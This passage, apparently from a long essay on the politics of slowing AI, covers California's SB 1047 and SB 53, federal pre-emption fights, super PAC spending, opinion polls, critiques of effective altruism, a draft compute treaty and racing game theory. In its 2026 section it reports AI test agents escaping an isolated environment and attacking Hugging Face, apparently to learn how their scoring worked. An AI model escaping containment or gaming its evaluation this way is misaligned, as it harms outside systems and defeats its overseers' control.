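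Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. He was right, because a model that helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon would be enough to justify the bill. The argument for it therefore depended much less on fear of extinction than parts of the pause letter did.

### The veto

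Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could make people feel safer than they were. He also wanted rules to depend on how people used an AI system, for example in critical decisions or with sensitive data. But he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

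His first objection is a good one, since computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it is a reason to pass a broader law, which the companies lobbying for a veto would have liked even less. His second objection applies better to ordinary harms, such as a biased system for sorting job applications, than to catastrophic ones. A general model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

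Senator Scott Wiener replied through his office that developers now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only promises that nobody could enforce. An elected governor had vetoed his bill after hearing from both sides. Whatever its merits, the veto shows that the movement could not impose its will on California.

### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 Wiener used their work in a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It does not require yearly audits or ban the release of dangerous models. Wiener's office described it as writing into law promises that companies had already made.

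The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis, records that the bill passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 45–7. The unanimous vote was on a narrower version, before Wiener added the rules on safety frameworks. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and Newsom signed it that September.

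New York's RAISE Act, written by the state legislator Alex Bores, became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Its final version closely follows SB 53. The corresponding measure in Illinois was SB 315, in 2026.

Utah is a better test of whether only effective altruists want such laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to sell technology for Google, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then told the state Senate's majority leader the bill was "unfixable", and the Senate never passed it. In June Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for reasons other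 than the bill.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

US federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to do some of this without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has that power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy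 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, after the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued but before any court ruled.

A single national law is a reasonable goal. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so a rule made in California can affect people in Ohio, who have no vote there but are represented in Congress. But the ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from making rules without putting national ones in their place, and an executive order doesn't require a vote. It is also odd to object that safety rules might become permanent while trying to stop voters in every state from changing their own state's rules for a decade.

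In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in the House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the first draft. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applied only to developers who trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports.

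After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted the changes by December 1 and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

### Do safety rules protect large companies?

The elitism charge often comes with a claim about profit. A writer on Dossier accuses effective altruists and Anthropic of wanting to install "a public-private class of permanent gatekeepers" who would make it impossible for newcomers to compete. David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic when he was the White House's AI adviser. This argument is the bootlegger half of Andreessen's theory, and it would be a strong objection to a law that required every AI company to get a licence.

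The usual reply to the charge that regulation protects large developers is that size thresholds exempt smaller ones. Suppose the safety plan and audit required by SB 1047 cost $2 million a year. A developer that spent $100 million training a model would pay an extra 2%, while a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. The bill also proposed a publicly owned computing cluster to widen access for start-ups and academics, although the legislature would have had to fund it separately. Most of the largest developers opposed the bill, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them, though they might still welcome a weaker law that overrode stricter ones.

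Thresholds need care because computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. SB 1047 would no longer cover that run, because of its cost test, but a law that counted only operations would apply to smaller and smaller companies. SB 53 and the Utah bill dealt with this by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. But every exemption for small companies leaves a gap in safety, since a virus designed with a cheap model would kill just as many people. A legislator therefore can't fully satisfy both Newsom's objection and the complaint about start-ups.

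Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, warns in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and might drive some services out of a state. That is plausible, but his examples were age checks and differing definitions of AI products, and laws that apply only to the largest developers don't cause those problems. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the economist's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

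SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, which is too recent to show whether it helps large companies.

### The money on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. These committees may spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The network's donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light federal rules in place of state laws, and it raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

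Two former congressmen, one from each party, lead a rival network called Public First, which wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

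| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Accelerationists can fairly say that their opponents aren't a poor grassroots movement, but Public First's money isn't simply effective altruist money. Some of it comes from people who worry about AI for the movement's reasons, but Anthropic is also a business, and rules that match what it already does would cost it less than they would cost a careless rival. Money on the accelerationist side can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog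 says broke disclosure rules.

Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects its choice of races. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, and many of the network's candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same pattern among cryptocurrency committees, which won all 74 races where they backed the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

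Bores lost a New York primary in June, although Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. His defeat is the best-known example of industry money beating a supporter of regulation, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) says that "Big Tech's coffers" buried him. The campaign against him may have hurt its backers more than it hurt him. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a plan to give a second $25 million.

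In November Wiener won election to Congress with Public First's help. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* and Miller and colleagues both report. The network also spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so these results don't show how much voters cared about AI laws, but they do suggest that the donors got less for their money than they had hoped.

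The charge that nobody consented is therefore weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since elected legislators passed them, opponents had a hearing, and later legislatures can repeal them. But it keeps some force because a few rich donors are paying for so much of the argument. A legislator who watches two networks spend over $20 million on one primary may decide never to introduce an AI bill, and voters can't hold that against him if they never hear about the bill.

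Money also achieves more when spent on stopping a law than on passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Democrats will have 56. Opponents can block a new AI law with 41 senators, while its supporters have to win over at least four Republican senators, the House and a president who can veto it.

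## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until the public consents

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, released a second public appeal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Voters can replace the legislators who passed SB 53, but no country has held a vote on whether companies should build superintelligence.

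The people who signed the statement had little in common politically. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, the Pope's AI adviser, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan also signed. This mix makes it hard to call the demand an effective altruist project. The statement's own page shows 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015. But signatories are self-selected, so even the larger count is weak evidence of what the public wants.

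Some signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell says in the institute's press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The text describes a moratorium, since the prohibition would end once both conditions were met, but it would last forever if nobody ever found a way to control superintelligence.

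The statement doesn't specify how to establish either condition. If "broad scientific consensus" meant nine in ten AI researchers, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the prohibition in place after the public wanted it to end. It is also unclear whose support would count as public support. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would include only about 40 Americans and about 170 Chinese. Since the prohibition would stay in force until somebody showed that both conditions were met, any vagueness favours restraint. An accelerationist who respected public opinion could propose the opposite default, letting development continue until a majority voted to stop it.

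### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters began asking Americans about slowing AI soon after the pause letter. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked people whether they supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. It told them that some technology leaders had signed a letter calling for one and that others disagreed. About half supported the pause. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with slightly different wordings, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter.

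That June, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 people about a different statement, from the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A majority agreed. The survey didn't ask about a pause, and its authors warned that people who agree with the statement may not support any particular policy.

The Future of Life Institute released its own poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with the 2025 statement. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which said that proponents expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The polling firm reported that 64% were "not bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s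 AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that this figure combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles from a coalition that wants strict rules, came with a poll on prohibiting superintelligence. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a broader question about the pace of AI, and the Los Angeles Times reported the answers in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

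| Date | Source | Sample (US) | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | A pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| June 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,407 adults | Extinction risk from AI as a global priority | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Sept–Oct 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe |
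| March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibiting superintelligence for now | 69% in favour |
| Published October 2026 | Los Angeles Times | Adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The AP-NORC poll is more persuasive than the 2025 and March 2026 polls because the organisations behind those two want the answer they got. Its question was also simpler, and its respondents didn't have to read about superhuman AI first. Very few people in any of these surveys want AI to go faster. In the survey behind *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an earlier analysis, only 2.5% thought AI development was too slow, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% weren't sure, which leaves about half who thought it was too fast. The rise from about half to 64% may be real, but different pollsters asking different questions could easily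 produce a gap that large.

Support for slowing AI is therefore fairly well established, at least in America, but support for prohibiting it is less so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Six weeks later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Both findings could be true, because someone can like ordinary AI and still not want anyone to build a system far more intelligent than humans.

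Advocates have also exaggerated their support. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% had endorsed fast, unregulated development. But Bryson Gillette classed 16% as wanting companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous. Tegmark's 95% therefore includes people without a clear view and some who would let the companies continue.

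People who scored well on Bryson Gillette's quiz about what AI can already do were the most worried. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly measures whether someone already believes AI is dangerous. This weakens the apparent evidence against the idea that fear comes from ignorance.

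### Intensity, trade-offs and second thoughts

A majority can support a policy that hardly any of its members care about. In April 2023, when half the public supported a pause, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and 68% still said so in June. People seem more concerned now. In an October 2026 survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, one in three Americans said there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. Twice as many saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. A politician who slowed AI to prevent extinction might therefore get most of her support from people who want to protect their wages, and lose that support if the slowdown didn't protect wages.

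Surveys can make the public look calm or terrified about extinction, depending on the wording of the question and which figure someone cites. In the April survey, respondents chose from verbal options, and 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. In the June survey, respondents gave a percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and half of them put it at about 15% or more. The most common answer was around 1%, but a long tail of very high answers raised the average to 26%.

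Pollsters rarely ask what people would give up for a slowdown. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 58% considered the end of disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to. The pollsters didn't ask how many more years people would wait for cures in exchange for a given reduction in the danger, and Bostrom's models of delay depend on that judgement. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half also said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A government may not be able to achieve all of these, and the poll doesn't show which one people would give up.

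Some respondents were probably making up their minds on the spot. Rethink Priorities worried about eliciting "pseudo-opinions" on a subject most people had hardly considered, and the 2025 answers have a similar problem. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Many must have supported both, even though a pause would stop the development that regulation would allow.

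Political scientists use deliberative polls to learn what people think after they have studied and discussed an issue. Researchers survey a random sample, give the members balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts on each side, and then repeat the survey. Citizens' assemblies are similar but usually end with recommendations. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on AI with about 1,500 people in four countries, but it was about how chatbots should behave. No citizens' assembly or deliberative poll seems to have covered a slowdown or a prohibition. Participants wouldn't necessarily favour one, since the Cambridge residents who spent four months studying recombinant DNA voted to let the research go ahead.

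The public may not want to make the decision itself. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Voters can leave a technical question to experts without giving up democratic control, as long as they can take the decision back. But a movement that objects to a few companies deciding for everyone can't assume that the public wants a referendum instead.

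### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge when they charged the field with elitism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). In their view, the field grew out of a small group with unusual values, whom they call techno-utopians. These people combine longtermism with the hope that technology will transform human beings and let a vast civilisation spread through space.

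Cremer and Kemp argue that those values are built into the usual definition of existential risk. If a catastrophe is anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, somebody has to say what that potential is. If ten billion people lived contentedly on Earth for a billion years and never left, a techno-utopian would count it as an existential catastrophe, though most people would probably call it a success. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from the question of what would make extinction bad, so that people with other values can use the research.

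Cremer and Kemp worry about some of the remedies the same small group proposes, particularly the universal surveillance Bostrom considers. They recommend bringing in more disciplines and more kinds of people, and giving the public a say through, for example, citizens' assemblies. When Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she also proposed that the movement break up its large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for criticism and give ordinary members some control over how funders spend money. She wrote that some colleagues had advised against publishing the paper for fear of putting off funders.

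The 2023 polls give some support to the claim that the field is unrepresentative. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid impact. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. If the public had controlled the movement's budget in 2023, it would probably have spent far more on preventing nuclear war.

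Effective altruists can answer that being unrepresentative doesn't make them wrong about a danger. But being right about it wouldn't entitle them to choose the remedy, just as epidemiologists can estimate how many lives a lockdown would save but can't impose one. Cremer and Kemp's objection is most serious where a field's estimates depend on its values, as when someone multiplies a risk by the number of people who might someday live in other galaxies.

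The case for slowing AI also doesn't need techno-utopian values, because it can be made with the calculations that count only people alive now. So Cremer and Kemp's criticism of longtermism doesn't defeat every argument for restraint, but it does mean advocates should use arguments that people outside the movement could accept.

Effective altruists can point out that donors may spend their own money as they like, and that a popular vote would tend to fund causes that are already popular. Both points are reasonable when the money buys malaria nets, but weaker when it pays for campaigns to change the law for everyone. The movement took up one of Cremer's suggestions in 2022, when the forum held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism, but the same people remained in charge of the funding.

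Cremer and Kemp also think democracies make better decisions about catastrophic risks, because ordinary people would be more careful than technologists. They may be right about superintelligence, but voters were also careful about nuclear power, and they closed reactors that were safer than the coal plants that replaced them.

### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to dangerous surgery leaves out that a patient accepts the danger only for herself, while launching superintelligence would endanger everyone. If 60% of the world agreed to the launch, more than 3 billion people would be in danger without having consented, and they could not be exempted.

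Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that forbidding all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, suggests a more practical test, under which a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Traffic passes this test because pedestrians use ambulances and buses and eat food that arrives by truck. For superintelligence to pass, a farmer in Bangladesh would have to gain enough from it to make up for her share of the danger, and somebody would have to guarantee her that gain. AI companies have made no such guarantee, though a government could require one.

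Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with incurable cancer may want superintelligence launched despite the risk, in the hope of a cure, and a prohibition would prevent that without her consent. A rule against changing anyone's chance of survival without their permission would therefore forbid both launching superintelligence and delaying it.

To break the tie, supporters of restraint usually say that killing someone is worse than failing to save her. Accelerationists can reply that a prohibition does more than fail to help, since the state would use force against people willing to build the cure. The better argument for waiting is that it leaves more choices open. A majority that regrets a prohibition can repeal it, though too late for those who died in the meantime. Nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone, so a decision to launch needs wider agreement than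 a decision to wait, as long as waiting doesn't itself put humanity in serious danger.

People who haven't been born can't consent to anything. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, and a world body could appoint someone similar. Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that this person should care a great deal about extinction and very little about a delay of a few decades. But if a representative cast one vote for every possible future person, the living would always lose. Letting longtermists speak for the future could give a small movement more votes than everybody alive. An advocate for future people should be able to testify, demand evidence and perhaps force a second vote, but she shouldn't be able to outvote the people who would be harmed by waiting.

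Developers who go ahead also decide for everyone. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complained when the statement came out that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". Using the products can count as consent to risks a customer takes herself, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not to risks for her neighbour, who may never have used one. Elected governments could also stop the companies and have chosen not to. This gives developers some democratic legitimacy in their own countries, but not in the rest of the world, where people share the danger and can't vote in American elections.

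### What enforcing a prohibition would take

The statement does not cover enforcement. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty to show what a prohibition might look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

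The treaty would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Developers could do smaller runs freely, and people could keep using existing models. By outside estimates, OpenAI had already used about 20 times the treaty's maximum to train GPT-4 before the pause letter. SB 1047's threshold was 100 times higher than the treaty's maximum, and developers who crossed it only had to meet safety rules.

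To find violations, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and chip factories would have to account for new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the prohibited level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. Small clusters outside the system could therefore still break the lower limit.

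Limits on chips wouldn't be enough if, as Tegmark expects, developers learn to build equally capable AI with far less hardware. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, and better methods cut this by a factor of three every year. After about four years, a developer could train it within the legal limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. If the factor were only 1.3, this would take nearly 18 years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers.

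Arms control offers precedents for much of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts cameras and seals on nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons. The New START treaty allowed America and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year each. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. A member can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, although none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspecting a large data centre would be no more intrusive than inspecting a chemical plant.

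The rules on small clusters and the research ban go much further. A university department or a start-up can easily own more than 16 such chips, whereas hardly any keep plutonium. None of those treaties stops scientists from publishing anything as general as a better way to train neural networks. The closest precedent is American law on nuclear weapons, which has treated their design as secret since 1946, no matter who works it out. That law covers a narrow subject with few civilian uses, but methods for training AI also help people who design drugs or translate books.

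This would still be far less intrusive than watching every person on Earth, since inspectors would focus on computing hardware and a limited number of researchers. It could become more intrusive if better methods let someone train a dangerous model on a few home computers. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty opens some routes to authoritarianism, though they think the present course opens more. They also expect it to cost industry money, expose secrets, give up America's lead and delay useful AI systems.

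The treaty doesn't fit the statement's demand for public support very well. An executive council would govern it, with only America and China as members at first, because a small council can change the rules quickly. Those two countries have about a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese can't vote their government out. Other countries could join, and those that refused might face sanctions. The coalition would disrupt any continued work on building superintelligence. Accelerationists who fear that a few people will decide for everyone have more reason to object to this council than to the statement's signatories. Scher and colleagues could reply that only powerful countries can make such a treaty work, and that a handful of companies are deciding now. They also say that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

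### Whether other countries would stop

Even people who want to slow AI often think one country can't do it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A prohibition that bound only American companies would therefore buy little time.

Supporters of a race go further and argue that each country should move as fast as it can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the growth model that favours speed, wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters fear that the first country with artificial general intelligence could dominate all the others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent the argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off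 if neither raced. In their example, a country gets 3 points if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival does.

They object that these payoffs leave out most of the danger. Racing could produce an AI that nobody controls. A country that thought it was about to lose could start a war to stop its rival from winning, and a winner could use its power for tyranny. Rapid change could damage one institution after another until society collapsed, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems that each did what their owners asked. These dangers depend on different assumptions, so rejecting one is little reason to reject the rest. If the five were independent and each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

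Suppose the danger costs each country 1.5 points if one of them races and 3 if both do. These numbers are only an illustration, but they change the game:

| A country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, ignoring the danger | 3 | 0 |
| Race, ignoring the danger | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, counting the danger | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race, counting the danger | 2.5 | −1 |

As in Grace's game at moderate levels of danger, a country should now hold back if its rival does, and race only if its rival races. With these payoffs, it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Imperfect inspections could then make a big difference, because they only have to raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back above 50%.

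Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense for a country whose rival is certain to race, but they don't think the rival's choice is fixed. A country can influence that choice, and racing gives the rival a reason to race too. The country can offer to cooperate instead, perhaps with carefully designed threats against anyone who breaks an agreement. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. If it couldn't, coming second would be less terrible than supporters of racing assume.

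Their reply depends on governments believing in the danger. A leader who agrees with Verdon that the risk is close to zero still faces the original prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is her best choice whatever anyone else does. If even one such leader governed a country able to build superintelligence, holding back would be a mistake for the others unless they could stop her.

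## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the US administration's campaign against effective altruism

In the second half of 2026, some of the people building the most advanced AI systems asked for development to slow down, and the president of the United States called the danger a hoax. Until then, American politicians had mostly argued about individual AI bills. From September, officials also attacked effective altruism by name and blamed it for the demand to slow down.

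### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House accord

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation of effective altruism. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. On July 28, about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development.

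In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training too. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The post got 170 million views, according to *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, by the right-wing blogger DataRepublican. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind soon afterwards with a similar warning, and Josh Engels said he had left the same company to join METR.

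Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, he warned that competitive pressure could never justify letting AI's abilities outrun the work of aligning and monitoring it. He proposed three steps: AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. That step mainly requires a company to give up some secrecy. The other two are much harder because they need rivals to cooperate.

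Altman and Amodei took the case to the UN Security Council later that month. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* ("What effective altruism is, and its link with AI"), reports that both men told the council no state or company could manage the risks alone. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and on September 28 it dropped plans to release the newest one, which had appeared too dangerous in testing.

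The next day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The provision for an external auditor resembles Amodei's first step, so Trump had endorsed a mild form of precaution about two weeks after dismissing the danger. Congress was still arguing over the FRONTIER Act at the start of December.

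### What the president and his officials said

Trump dismissed the warnings on September 14, the Monday after Amodei's essay. He phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that robots would not be taking over. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that he said, "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared the warnings to the claims of Russian election interference and to his own impeachments, and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

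Chip shares had fallen sharply after Amodei's essay, and Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks Trump was mainly protecting the stock market. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also mentions the fear of falling behind China. Both reasons concern the harm a slowdown would do, and someone could hold them while believing that the danger from AI is real. Trump denies the danger altogether, so he avoids the difficult task of weighing it against that harm.

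The Defense Department posted a picture of Trump with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" from its @DoWCTO account. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) includes a screenshot of the post. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the movement's ideology was "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, had already responded with a jibe about "defective altruism" when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions.

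David Sacks was already making the argument behind these attacks in November 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. He blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks says that companies like Anthropic talk about safety to get rules that will hurt their competitors, and that the ultimate aim is a global power grab by bureaucrats.

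In late September a memo making similar accusations circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it for Axios, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. Some later reports called it a White House memo, which makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser named Amodei as a builder of the network, and listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without tying them directly to him.

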